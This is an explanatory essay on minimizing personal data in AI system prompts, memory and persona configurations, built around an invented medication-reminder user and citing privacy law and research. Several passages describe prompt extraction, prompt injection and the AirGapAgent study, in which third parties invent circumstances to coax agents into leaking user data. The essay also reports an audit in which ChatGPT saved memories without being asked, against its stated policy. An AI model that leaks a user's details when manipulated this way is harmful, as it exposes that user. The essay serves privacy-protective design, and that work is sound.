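# Data minimization for personal details in AI system prompts and persona configurations

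## Personal details in a model's context, and what minimization means

Data minimization is the practice of using only the personal data that a stated purpose needs. Privacy engineers have recommended it for decades, and European law requires it. It matters for AI assistants because a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, has no stored record of the user and must be given any personal details it uses. For an assistant to greet a user by name or take her diagnosis into account, its deployer (the company that built the assistant on top of the model) has to put the name and the diagnosis into the text that the model processes before it answers. Engineers call all of that text the context.

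Maria is an invented user of a medication-reminder assistant. The deployer's database holds her user profile, which consists of twelve facts: her name, age (58), type 2 diabetes, dose of the diabetes drug metformin, penicillin allergy, past depression, address, phone number, employer, insurance number, daughter's name and the time she wakes up. Maria typed some of these into a sign-up form, the deployer imported others from her pharmacy, and the assistant saved the rest when she mentioned them in conversation.

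An assistant does not need Maria's insurance number to remind her to take a pill at breakfast. But she may also ask whether a new antibiotic is safe for her, and then her penicillin allergy matters a great deal. The deployer cannot know in advance which facts her next question will require, and much of the disagreement about how to design such products comes from this uncertainty.

### How a request is assembled

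Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines the context as the set of tokens (words or pieces of words) that go into the model when it generates text. The context includes system instructions, tools, outside data and the message history. In Maria's case, the deployer's software begins with the system prompt, which the deployer writes and the user normally does not see. It might include instructions to be brief and to refer questions about changing a dose to a pharmacist. The software then adds the user profile, often by pasting it into the system prompt, followed by the conversation so far, any documents it has looked up (the leaflet for metformin, say) and Maria's newest message. It sends all of this as one request to the inference provider, the company whose servers run the model, which may not be the company that trained it.

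The model keeps nothing from one request to the next. Anthropic's developer guide, *Using the Messages API*, describes the interface as stateless by default, so developers send the full conversation history each time. In the guide's examples, a two-word greeting uses 12 input tokens, and the follow-up question uses 30 because the greeting and its reply are sent again with it. Developers can even write the assistant's earlier messages themselves, since the request is the model's only record of the conversation.

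The *k*th call in a conversation carries *k* messages from the user and *k* − 1 replies, so *n* calls carry *n*² messages in total, counting repeats. If Maria writes ten messages in one conversation, the deployer sends a hundred, and it sends a fact from her first message ten times even if no profile exists.

Providers have begun to store conversations for deployers, but this has limited effect. OpenAI's developer guide to conversation state describes a stored conversation object and a way to link each response to the previous one. The model still has to process the earlier text on every call, and with linked responses OpenAI bills all of it as input again. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) date a similar feature, message threads, to November 2, 2026. Later requests in a thread carry only the new messages, but the thread expires five minutes after the last request. An assistant that speaks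 to Maria at breakfast and again at lunch would therefore have to start a new thread.

The "memory" in consumer assistants also depends on adding text to the model's context. According to OpenAI's *How does Reference saved memories work?*, ChatGPT keeps saved memories until the user deletes them, and it may add relevant information from past conversations to new ones.

Microsoft's *Step 4*, a tutorial on giving an AI agent memory, shows how easily a fact can end up in every request. The sample program watches for the phrase "my name is" and stores the word that follows. Before each later run, it adds a line to the model's instructions that gives the user's name and tells the model always to use it. The program includes the name even when the tutorial's next question is what 2 + 2 makes, because adding it every time takes less code than deciding when it is relevant. A first name in a teaching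 example does little harm, but the same method could add a diagnosis to every request just as easily.

### Two kinds of persona

Developers often keep personal details in a persona configuration, which can mean stored text about the character the model plays, the user it addresses, or both. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the research along this line. In role-playing, the developer assigns the model a persona, such as "You are Rosa, a patient retired nurse who speaks in short sentences." In personalization, the model adapts to the user's persona, such as "The user is Maria, 58, who has type 2 diabetes." A single system prompt can hold both.

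The difference matters a great deal for privacy. In this example, Rosa is fictional, so the deployer can describe her at any length without exposing anyone, whereas every line about Maria describes a real patient. The two kinds sometimes overlap. *From Persona to Personalization* (2024), a survey of role-playing agents, gives the example of a philosophy tutor who speaks as Socrates. The tutor combines a demographic persona (an ancient Greek philosopher), a character persona (Socrates himself) and an individualized persona that develops through its exchanges with the student. Only the individualized persona contains facts about the student, but it is in the same configuration as the other two. The survey also includes celebrities among character personas, and a living celebrity has privacy interests too. A digital twin, the subject of *AI YOU Town* (2026), is modeled on the user, so a description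 of the character also describes the user.

Minimization therefore applies mainly to the user's side of the configuration, and to the character's side wherever a real person stands behind the character.

### What counts as personal data

The legal vocabulary comes largely from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016). *What is personal data?*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, quotes the GDPR's central definition: "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". All twelve facts in the profile meet this definition, including the waking time. The daughter's name is also personal data about the daughter, who may never have heard of the assistant.

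Details about Maria can still be personal data after her name is deleted. The European Commission's *Definitions of "personal data" and "processing"* explains that pieces of information that identify someone only in combination are also personal data. There may be only one 58-year-old with diabetes at Maria's address, or at her employer if the firm is small.

The GDPR gives health data stricter protection as one of its special categories. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Data concerning health* reproduces the definition, which covers physical and mental health and includes the provision of health care where it reveals something about a person's condition. At least four of the facts about Maria qualify: her diabetes, metformin dose, allergy and past depression. A deployer that deletes the diabetes diagnosis but keeps the dose hides very little, because metformin is mainly a diabetes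 drug.

A deployer might instead replace "Maria" with "User 17" and keep a table that links the two, which produces pseudonymized data. Under the European Union's definition, nobody can attribute such data to a specific person without additional information, which the holder must keep separately and protect. The European Commission still treats pseudonymized data as personal if someone can use them to re-identify the person. Data are anonymous, and outside the GDPR, only when the person is no longer identifiable. These definitions have been under negotiation. White reported in October 2026, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that the member states want to keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymization.

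These categories don't determine whether a particular disclosure is appropriate. To judge that, many privacy researchers use contextual integrity, a theory from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. In this theory, sharing information respects privacy when it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. ("Context" here means a social setting, such as a clinic or a workplace, not the text a model reads.) The judgment depends on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. Maria told her doctor about her depression in confidence, for treatment. The norms of medicine allow the doctor to tell a psychiatrist, but they are violated if the same information reaches her employer. A model's context at a cloud company is a newer destination for personal information, and its norms are less settled.

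Contextual integrity and data minimization can lead to different conclusions about the same fact. Knowing about Maria's depression might help an assistant choose a gentler tone, so a deployer could argue that the fact serves a purpose, but Maria could still object that she never disclosed it for that. Her address is the reverse case. She gives it to pharmacies all the time and would hardly mind if this one had it, but a pill reminder doesn't require it.

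### The dimensions of minimization

A precise version of minimization for prompts comes from Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*. They allow three actions on each sensitive detail in a message. One can redact it, which means putting a placeholder in its place ("New York" becomes "[GEOLOCATION]"). One can abstract it, or make it vaguer ("a city in the U.S."). Or one can retain it. The minimized message is the solution to

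maximize Priv(τ(*x*; *a*)) subject to Util(R(F(τ(*x*; *a*)))) ≥ γ

Here *x* is the original message, *a* is the list of actions, one per detail, and τ(*x*; *a*) is the message after those actions. F is the model that answers. R replaces the placeholders in the answer with the original details, so a reply addressed to "[NAME]" becomes one addressed to Maria. Priv measures privacy, Util measures the quality of the restored answer, and γ is the lowest acceptable quality. The best version of the message is the most private one whose restored answer has a quality of at least γ. Oversharing is anything the user discloses beyond what that version contains.

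Suppose Maria asks what to do about a metformin tablet she forgot this morning. Her name can probably be replaced with a placeholder and her age with "in her fifties", but the drug and the dose have to stay. Which details can be removed also depends on the model F, since it appears in the condition, and one model may need a detail that another can do without.

The formula covers one message to one model. It leaves out how often the detail is sent and what happens to it afterwards. Article 25 of the European Union's regulation is broader, applying the duty to the amount of data, the extent of the processing, the storage period and the accessibility of the data. The amount includes the level of detail as well as the volume, according to Hunton's *EDPB Publishes Guidelines on Data Protection by Design and by Default*, a law firm's summary of draft guidance from Europe's data protection authorities.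 For a deployer, these duties cover how many facts it sends and in what detail, how often it sends them, how many companies receive them, and how long each company keeps them.

Suppose the assistant calls the model 40 times a day for Maria, counting reminders, replies and background checks. If every call includes her full profile of twelve facts, the assistant makes 12 × 40 = 480 transmissions of a fact per day, at least 160 of them about her health. A deployer could reduce the total to 120 by trimming the profile to three facts, or to 60 by keeping all twelve but including them only in the five calls a day that involve a change of medicine.

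The other two dimensions multiply the baseline. If a second company relays each request to the provider, each of the 480 transmissions is received twice, for a total of 960 receipts. OpenAI saves response objects for 30 days by default, though developers can switch this off, and it sets no such limit for stored conversations. A provider that kept the text of every request for 30 days would hold 14,400 copies of facts about Maria at any moment. It would hold none under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider's promise not to store prompts and answers after processing a request. Improving one dimension can also worsen another. With Anthropic's message threads, for example, the deployer sends old messages less often because the provider keeps them for a while.

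The figure of 480 measures exposure, not harm. It gives the waking time the same weight as the depression, and the provider learns nothing new from the fortieth copy of a fact. Each extra copy adds one more place from which the fact could leak and one more occasion for the model to bring it up when it should not.

### Three designs and what divides them

Full-profile prompting puts all twelve facts in the context of every request, so the model always has any fact a task might require. Retrieval on demand keeps the profile outside the context and fetches individual facts when a task requires them, such as the allergy when Maria asks about an antibiotic. On-device redaction removes or replaces personal details in the prompt before it leaves Maria's phone. Deployers can combine these designs, for instance by always sending the name and fetching the rest as needed.

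The choice among them depends first on how much personal information the model needs to do the job well, because a fact that improves no answer is hard to defend under any design. It also depends on whether the model will reveal what is in its context. Outsiders may try prompt extraction, which means getting the model to reveal the hidden text it has read, or prompt injection, which means planting text that makes the model follow their instructions instead of the deployer's. The model may also reveal a fact with no attacker involved. A third factor is how far Maria can trust the companies that carry and process her prompts, since she doesn't control their logs or staff. The law also varies by place. The GDPR applies one general principle to all personal data, while the rules in the United States depend largely on whether the user is a child and on who holds the health data.

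## The case for giving the model the full user profile

Suppose Maria is allergic to penicillin and her dentist prescribes amoxicillin, a form of penicillin. She asks the assistant whether she can take it with her other pills, but doesn't mention her allergy. Full-profile prompting includes the allergy in the model's context, whereas retrieval on demand depends on software identifying it as relevant to her question. If the software fails to do so, Maria gets a fluent answer with no sign that anything is wrong.

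Silent failures like this are the main argument for full-profile prompting. OpenAI's developer guide *Context Engineering for Personalization*, published in January 2026, recommends something close to it. The blogger heriver summarizes the reasoning in *State Management with Long-Term Memory Notes using OpenAI Agents SDK*. According to that summary, searching a user's history by meaning is fragile, cannot settle conflicts between old and new facts, and fails silently when the phrasing varies, so developers should instead keep a structured record of the user, with explicit rules about which entry takes precedence. Stas in Ops' *OpenAI Guide to Context Personalization* (2026) describes a profile and a set of long-term notes, from which the software inserts relevant parts into the prompt. The software still selects some information, but from a short and orderly record.

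Even a good search misses some facts, and the misses add up. Suppose 100,000 people like Maria each ask five questions a year that depend on a stored medical fact, and the search finds the fact 98% of the time. The assistant would give 10,000 answers a year without a fact it needed. Many of those would do no harm, since a pharmacist might catch the problem. But the deployer could make sure the model had the fact every time by adding perhaps 150 tokens to each request, and Google's Gemini 3 accepts a million, according to Venkatachary (2026), in *Building Personal Intelligence*. (The model might still overlook a fact it has.)

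A second argument is that the full profile makes answers more coherent and specific. OpenAI's *Context Engineering* (2025) warns that an agent loses coherence when developers preserve too little context, although it also warns that too much can distract the agent or make it fail. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announces a new memory system for ChatGPT, gives an example in which a user asks what to buy to get automatic flash metering for "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT gives a generic shopping list and leaves the user to check compatibility. With memory, it names a trigger that fits the user's camera, housing and one of their two kinds of flash, and warns that probably no single trigger works fully with both. The example, which OpenAI chose, shows that the right facts help a lot, but a system that fetched only the camera details would have done just as well.

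Speed and simplicity also favor the full profile. Letta, a company that makes a framework for building AI agents, has developers store key facts in blocks of text that its software adds to the start of the prompt. Letta's *Memory blocks (core memory)* describes the blocks as "always visible - no retrieval needed". One block describes the agent's persona and another describes the user. In Letta's example, the user block holds a name, a job and a preference for concise answers, which Letta says is for more "personalized and friend-like conversation". The block can hold 5,000 characters, many times the length of Maria's profile. A post on the company's forum, *How does memory work in Letta?*, apparently written by its AI support agent, adds that retrieval would cause delay and not guarantee that the most relevant information is present. None of these pages gives a measurement of the delay.

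The best real-world evidence for keeping personal facts within reach comes from a separate space for health in ChatGPT, which OpenAI gave to a limited group of users in early 2026. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 70% of these users' health-related conversations took place outside that space. For example, people planning meals wanted ChatGPT to take a food allergy into account without first moving to another part of the app. This supports the claim that nobody can predict where a medical fact will matter. However, the figure doesn't show how many of those conversations needed the user's records, and ChatGPT could also account for the allergy by fetching it when food comes up, which is roughly what OpenAI went on to do.

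A full profile can also be too large to fit in the prompt. Venkatachary reports that a user's emails and photos alone often exceed a million-token context by orders of magnitude, so Google has to select from them, a process it calls context packing. Full-profile prompting therefore works only after a person or program has reduced the user's data to a short list.

### Contracts and access controls

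A deployer that sends the full profile has to protect it in other ways. Contracts can forbid the inference provider from keeping Maria's data or training on it. Access controls can limit which employees and programs can open her profile, and retention limits can require each company to delete its copies by a set date. The system prompt can also tell the model to be discreet, for example by not mentioning Maria's depression unless she does. Google aims for similar behavior in Gemini, which Venkatachary writes is meant to avoid proactive assumptions about sensitive data such as health but will discuss such data if the user asks.

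The deployer can fairly argue that cloud software normally works this way. Maria's profile probably already sits on servers that the deployer rents from another company under a similar contract. Sending it to an inference provider adds one more company and one more contract. But all 480 daily transmissions still happen under these safeguards, and each safeguard depends on a company keeping its word or a model following an instruction.

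Salesforce, which sells customer-management software to businesses, has tried both protecting data by contract and removing it from the prompt. Its masking software finds sensitive details by their pattern, such as the digits of a Social Security number, or by labels on the customer's database fields. Salesforce's training material explains that the software replaces the first name in a prompt with the placeholder "Person_0". The software then restores the original details in the answer, like the function R in Zhou and colleagues' formula.

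Salesforce has turned off data masking for Agentforce, its product for building AI agents. Salesforce's *LLM Data Masking* explains that masking adds delay and hinders the agents' planning and actions, and that many customers report less accurate responses with it on. For example, an agent that has to list accounts similar to a given one needs specific details of that account. Masking remains on for simpler features, such as suggested service replies and field summaries. For agents, Salesforce relies on zero-retention agreements with the major model providers, along with guardrails and access controls that its customers set. It also announced plans to run Anthropic's Claude models inside its own network, so customer data would not have to leave.

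Salesforce gives no figures for the delay or the loss of accuracy, but it had presented masking as an integral part of its privacy protection, so it had good reason to keep masking if it could. Some of the trouble may come from masking too much. An agent looking for similar accounts needs the size and industry of the reference account, but it hardly needs the contact person's phone number. Salesforce's explanation is therefore decent evidence against masking everything sensitive in an agent's prompts, but much weaker evidence for sending every detail.

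### What the main assistants store

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved facts, mostly recorded after strong cues such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". A year later, OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* announced that memory would also draw on all past conversations. The 2026 version, which OpenAI calls dreaming, runs in the background, combines information from many conversations and revises it over time. After the trip, for example, it updates the entry to say that the user went to Singapore. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists other possible sources, including uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail.

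To remove a fact from ChatGPT, a user has to delete the saved memory, the conversation in which she mentioned the fact, and any other source that contains it. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. Another option, labeled "Don't mention this again", reduces future references to a fact but leaves the source in place. If Maria chose it for her depression, she would be relying on the model not to bring it up.

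Anthropic sorts facts by category before saving them. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes a set of short files, one per topic, which the user can read, edit or delete. Memory is on by default for individual plans, but Claude does not save sensitive topics such as health, religion or politics unless the user turns on a separate setting. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude shows a notice the first time it declines to save something because it is sensitive. Claude never saves certain information, such as government ID numbers, financial account numbers and immigration status, even on request.

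This policy has a drawback. In Anthropic's own example, when sensitive topics are on, Claude can remember a gluten allergy when it suggests recipes. The default settings exclude all health facts, so Claude would not save Maria's penicillin allergy either, the fact that makes the best case for a full profile. Anthropic leaves the choice to the user, which seems reasonable, but it works only if Maria sees the notice and understands what she gives up by declining.

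Google relies more on selection when a request arrives. Gemini analyzes each prompt to determine whether the user's instructions, past chats or connected apps could help, according to Google's description of its Personal Intelligence feature. By default, connected apps are off but the use of past chats is on, according to Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence*. Google does not train its models directly on a user's Gmail inbox or photo library, but Venkatachary adds that it does train on prompts and responses, and on the summaries, excerpts and inferences that help to answer those prompts. A detail from an email can therefore become training data once Gemini has used it in an answer.

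Outsiders know less about how much stored information enters each request. OpenAI says that ChatGPT looks for relevant context when it is likely to improve a response, not every time. But OpenAI also recommends saved memories for anything the user wants ChatGPT to always keep in mind, which suggests that saved memories go into every conversation. Anthropic is clearer about its older system, which some Enterprise customers still use. That system summarizes the user's chats every 24 hours and adds the summary to every new conversation outside a project. Anthropic's help page does not specify whether Claude receives all of the newer topic files or only some.

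Researchers have tried to fill this gap by extracting the assistants' hidden prompts. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether stored facts intrude where they don't belong, concludes from these prompts that the main assistants usually add a fixed set of memories at the start of each conversation. Extracted prompts are useful evidence, but they go out of date whenever a company changes its system. Users can't settle the question from the product itself. OpenAI cautions that its memory summary may omit details and that the list of sources under an answer may not show everything that shaped the answer.

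### An audit of real memories

The companies' policies also leave open what the software saves in practice. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 80 ChatGPT users recruited on the research platform Prolific. The participants used their right of access under the GDPR to obtain their data from OpenAI, then donated it. The records of 65 participants contained a total of 2,050 memories from 1,058 conversations.

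Only 84 of the entries, or 4%, followed a message with an explicit request. ChatGPT saved the other 96% without one. The researchers detected requests by searching for terms such as "remember", "store" and "add to memory". The search terms in the paper are English, and over 60% of the participants came from Europe, so the search may have missed some requests. But even if it missed two for every one it found, ChatGPT would have saved about 88% of the entries without an explicit request.

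The researchers used a language model, GPT-4o, to check each entry against the GDPR's definitions. It labeled 28% of the entries as containing personal data and 7% as containing special-category data, such as health information. These shares are approximate, because when two of the researchers labeled a sample of 100 entries by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time but with GPT-4o only 74% on average. The 28% is also probably low, since most statements that ChatGPT saves about an account holder seem to meet the GDPR's broad definition of personal data.

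Health information appears in only about 4% of all entries, but 35% of the participants with memories, roughly 23 of 65, had at least one such entry. If an assistant added every saved memory to every conversation, about a third of the people in such a sample would send health information to the model with every request, even for a recipe or a cover letter.

These findings conflict with OpenAI's stated policy, which, according to Dash and colleagues, is not to save sensitive information unless the user explicitly asks. All the participants were frequent users, and nearly three quarters were men. Their records come from the list of saved memories, which OpenAI has since supplemented with dreaming, so the figures may not describe ChatGPT today. OpenAI acknowledges on its current help page that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it.

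Legal categories also miss much of what people would consider private. Just over half of the entries recorded something about the user's state of mind, most often a wish or a goal. One described a user who felt lonely despite having friends and family, and another described a user who relied heavily on ChatGPT for advice because of money problems and limited access to doctors.

GPT-4o judged 77% of the entries to be direct statements or fair paraphrases of what the user had written, and 9% to have weak support or none. In one case, a user asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana. Some of the 9% may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o did not see, so the true error rate could be lower. At 9%, a profile of twelve facts would contain about one with weak or no support. Google reports similar mistakes, such as inferring that a user loves heavy metal from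 concert tickets that were a gift for a brother. Under full-profile prompting, the model receives an error like this with every request until somebody corrects it.

### Health features and their changing terms

Two large companies introduced dedicated health features in early 2026, and both kept medical data separate from the start. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (OpenAI, 2026), published on January 7, described a space with its own memories. ChatGPT could use an ordinary chat, such as one about a recent move, to answer a health question, but health information would "never flow back" into other chats. OpenAI also promised not to train its foundation models on conversations in the space. In March, *Introducing Copilot Health* (Gross, Hames and colleagues, 2026) announced that Microsoft isolates health conversations and data from its general Copilot assistant and does not use them for training.

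The day after OpenAI's announcement, Sara Geoghegan of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, warned that the company could change its terms at any time. She argued in EPIC's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (2026) that without regulation, only the company's own disclosures and promises bind ChatGPT.

OpenAI did change them. In July it dropped the separate space, after finding that most health conversations took place elsewhere, and let ChatGPT use connected medical records in any conversation. By default, ChatGPT would ask for permission first. Health conversations could now create general memories, although the records themselves would not do so directly. (Early users' old chats stayed in a project that still keeps its memories apart, and others can set up a similar project themselves.)

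The default permission changed in September. According to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, new connections now follow the user's general setting for plugins, which is "Allow low-risk actions" unless the user changes it. This default presumably lets ChatGPT read the records without asking each time, since the menu also has a narrower option, "Allow read actions".

The rule on training changed too. In July OpenAI promised not to train its foundation models on conversations that use connected records, whatever the user's settings. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), dated November 19, still rules out training on the records themselves but allows it on conversations that refer to them, depending on the user's settings. The help page *Health in ChatGPT* gives the July rule, which contradicts the notice unless the page is out of date.

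Users can undo much of this in their settings, and at least the July change made the product more convenient. It is still a problem for anyone who relies on a provider's safeguards to defend full-profile prompting, because OpenAI revised the terms for some of the most sensitive data it holds three times in less than eleven months. A deployer can negotiate a firmer contract than a consumer gets, but Maria will not see that contract and can't check whether it has changed.

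The same companies are more cautious with customers in regulated health care. In ChatGPT for Healthcare, the newer memory system is off by default. It is not covered by OpenAI's business associate agreement, the contract in which a vendor takes on duties under US health privacy law, and OpenAI tells customers not to enter patient information when using that system. Anthropic does not offer memory to organizations that have such an agreement with it. The legal work may just not have caught up with the product, but for now a clinic that wants long-term memory for patient data cannot rely on either company's standard health contract.

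### Published advice on what belongs in a prompt

Security guidance is more restrictive than much of this practice. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, covers hidden prompts in its 2025 list for language models. That entry, *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control, and to keep sensitive information in systems that the model does not directly access. Anthropic's *Reduce prompt leak* similarly advises leaving out details that Claude doesn't need for the task.

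A deployer could reply that both pages are mainly about company secrets. OWASP's examples include passwords, database names and a bank's transaction limits, and Anthropic's is a proprietary formula for calculating earnings. If Maria tricks the assistant into printing its system prompt, she mostly learns things about herself that she already knew. This is a fair point, and it makes the advice less decisive for user profiles. But the prompt also contains her daughter's name, and other people might see the output if they pick up Maria's unlocked phone or use prompt injection. OWASP's argument still applies in those cases, because the risk it describes comes from putting sensitive data where it should not be, whether or not anyone obtains the prompt's exact wording.

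Anthropic's page also weakens the case for relying on discretion. It warns that extra content makes Claude less likely to follow instructions not to leak, so adding more facts to the profile makes those instructions less reliable. It also warns that no method of preventing leaks is foolproof and that elaborate precautions can make the model worse at its main task.

Anthropic's advice is compatible with much of the argument for full profiles. A deployer could include Maria's allergy, diagnosis and dose in every request and leave out her insurance number, employer and address. The deployer wouldn't need retrieval software, which could miss those medical details, and the model would still have the allergy when she asked about amoxicillin.

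## The case for fetching details only when a task needs them

A deployer that trims Maria's profile to her allergy, diagnosis and dose still sends all three with each of the day's 40 calls. Most of those calls are routine, such as confirming that she took her morning pill, and need none of those details. If the deployer retrieves details only when a call needs them, her whole profile stays in its own database during the routine calls.

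A personal detail that isn't in the context can't leak from it. A model that never received Maria's history of depression can't mention it at the wrong moment, and an inference provider can't expose an insurance number it doesn't have. Retrieval relies mainly on the deployer's own software rather than on contracts and the model's discretion. That software can fail, but the deployer can at least test it.

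### How a fact reaches the model

When Maria asks about amoxicillin, the software first identifies the task as checking a new medicine. A gate then selects the fields this task may use, which are her allergy and her metformin dose. The software copies those two values into the context so the model can answer, then leaves them out of later requests.

The gate can be a fixed rule, such as a table that lists the permitted fields for each kind of task. A table is predictable and easy to audit, but somebody has to write it. For a pill reminder with twelve facts and perhaps fifteen kinds of task, that means 180 yes-or-no decisions, which a pharmacist could probably make in an afternoon. A general assistant would need far more, so its deployer is more likely to use a second model as the gate, which can handle unforeseen tasks but makes mistakes.

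*What to Remember, What to Reveal* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system called SP-Mem. When a user mentions a private detail, SP-Mem puts the exact value in a protected store and leaves a vaguer version, such as a range in place of a number, in the memory that the assistant searches freely. For each new question, a model determines whether the task requires an exact private value. If it does, the system asks the user for permission and restores only the values the task requires. If the user refuses, the assistant works from the vaguer versions.

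The researchers tested SP-Mem on 5,400 questions from 100 invented users. On questions that called only for the user's preferences, exact private values appeared in 0.33% of SP-Mem's answers, against 16% when the model had the user's full history of 21 dialogues. SP-Mem also used only 26% to 31% as many tokens as the full history did. However, a twelve-fact profile is so much shorter than 21 dialogues that running a gate could easily use more tokens than it saves.

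The effect on quality was mixed. A judge model compared answers based on SP-Mem with answers based on the full history, using questions where SP-Mem could use whatever the task required. The full-history answers were more useful in 29% to 55% of comparisons, depending on the model, and SP-Mem won or tied the rest. SP-Mem was better at tailoring answers to the user's preferences, perhaps because those preferences are harder to find in a long history.

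### A gate compared with a model that chooses for itself

Developers also call it "retrieval" when the main model has a search tool and looks up whatever seems useful. This saves tokens, but the model chooses what to look up after it has started reading the context, so a web page or a stranger's message there can influence the choice. A gate runs before the software assembles the context, and the deployer can keep outsiders' text away from the gate.

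Another approach is to improve the model's judgment about what to share. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes PrivacyChecker, a module that developers can add to an agent, and a second project that trains models to reason about who is involved and what information fits the situation. Both could make an assistant more discreet. But a model can decide whether to share a fact only after both the model and its provider have received it.

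The separation between gate and model goes back at least to *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues, 2024). They gave an agent a profile of 26 facts about an invented user and had it interact with a third party, such as a restaurant taking a booking. In the baseline design, the agent's prompt contained the whole profile and an instruction to share only what was appropriate. In AirGapAgent, a separate model called the minimizer read the user's task before the third party had sent anything, and passed on only the relevant fields. If the third party asks for more, the design sends the request to the user for approval.

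With Google's Gemini Ultra, the baseline agent protected 94% of the information it should have withheld when the third party simply asked, but 45% when the third party invented special circumstances to justify its questions. AirGapAgent protected 97% in both cases. With GPT-4, invented circumstances cut the baseline's protection from 94% to 31% and AirGapAgent's from 97% to 87%.

The gate also withheld some information that the task needed. The Gemini version of AirGapAgent shared 89% of the appropriate information, compared with 99% for the baseline. Even these scores may overstate its performance, because Gemini Ultra also produced the labels that defined what was appropriate. The models are old, and a current one would probably reject more of the invented stories. But the reason for having a gate doesn't depend on how easily the model is deceived, because an agent can only reveal information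 it has.

### The count for Maria

Maria's 40 daily calls fall into 8 sessions of 5 calls each. Suppose her first message in 6 of those sessions shows that the task needs two facts, which the software fetches for the second call. If both facts stay in the context until the session ends, the deployer sends 2 × 4 × 6 = 48 facts a day, counting repeats. If the software drops them after one call, the total is 2 × 1 × 6 = 12, compared with 480 for full-profile prompting.

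Dropping the fetched values may not be enough to reach the lower figure of 12, because the assistant's answer is likely to repeat them, for instance by telling Maria to avoid amoxicillin because of her penicillin allergy. Each later call includes the earlier messages, so if an answer repeats both facts, the remaining three calls include them too. The total is then 2 × (1 + 3) × 6 = 48 again. To get down to 12, the deployer would have to edit old answers or start a new conversation for each task.

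Both counts also assume that the gate runs on the deployer's own servers. If the deployer sends all twelve values to a hosted model once per session so that it can choose among them, the gate alone adds 12 × 8 = 96 transmissions. The deployer can avoid most of this by sending the model only the field names, such as "allergies".

When an assistant repeats a fact about a user, she may also reveal new ones. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) describes how an agent's answer may reflect something it has inferred about the user, such as her age. She may then confirm or correct it, and the software saves her reply. In experiments with a language model playing the user, a short instruction not to state or presuppose personal attributes reduced this leakage to about the level of an agent without memory, with little loss of quality. Anonymizing the user's messages or the memory did not achieve this.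 A deployer that fetches facts should probably also tell the model not to repeat them unless the answer requires it.

### When another person joins the conversation

A gate can ask who will see a fact instead of what the task requires. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes a rule of this kind for assistants that take part in both private and group conversations. The software records who was present when it learned each fact. Before it assembles a new prompt, it admits fact *F* to conversation *C* only if

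V(*C*) ⊆ Aud(*F*)

Here V(*C*) is the set of people in the current conversation and Aud(*F*) is the set who were present when the software recorded the fact. Everyone now present must also have been present then. If Maria mentioned her depression in private and her daughter later joins a chat about pill times, the software leaves out the depression. It can include Maria's allergy if her daughter was there when Maria mentioned it. When the software cannot tell who is present, it treats the conversation as public and includes only public facts.

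Liu tested the rule in 79 synthetic scenarios. In all of them, the software kept the permitted facts and let no forbidden fact into the context. It also fell back to public facts in all 16 scenarios that tested the fallback. Liu points out that the rule excludes forbidden facts by design, because it is a simple membership test. The experiment therefore shows that the code applies the rule correctly, but it can't show whether the rule forbids the right facts.

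The rule is sometimes too strict. Maria's daughter may have known about the diabetes for years, but if Maria told the assistant in private, the software withholds it from their joint chat. Liu accepts this because working out what people already know would bring back the guesswork that the rule avoids. The rule is also too loose for data minimization. When Maria is alone with the assistant, which is nearly always, the rule allows all twelve facts, including her insurance number. It also doesn't limit what the inference provider receives, because it considers only the participants in the conversation. A deployer would still need to filter the facts by task.

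### Facts the gate misses

The gate's most dangerous mistake is to leave out the allergy when Maria asks about amoxicillin. This is the silent failure behind the case for a full profile, and the evidence on it is not reassuring. SP-Mem failed to recognize 8% to 16% of the tasks that required private information. In the earlier example of 100,000 people asking five such questions a year, a gate that missed the fact that often would produce 40,000 to 80,000 incomplete answers instead of 10,000. (SP-Mem's own misses are milder than this suggests, because the assistant still has the vaguer version of the fact.)

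*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result for a simpler kind of retrieval. The study used PersistBench to measure cross-domain leakage, in which a stored fact from one part of a user's life inappropriately affects an answer about another. Pulipaka and colleagues had found a median failure rate of 53% on these tests across 18 models, with all the memories in the prompt. Pulipaka's team had searched for combinations of memories and questions that cause failures, so failures should be less common in ordinary conversations.

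The retrieval system in the comparison converted each memory and question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It included a memory only if the similarity between the two lists exceeded a threshold. At a threshold of 0.50, leakage fell from 56.2% of cases to 24.4%, averaged over seven models. But the share of cases in which the model failed to make full use of a helpful memory rose from 23.3% to 71.3%. The test is strict, since most of its questions require several memories and partial use counts as failure. The failure rate also depends heavily on the threshold, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro it was 0% at 0.25 and 65% at 0.50.

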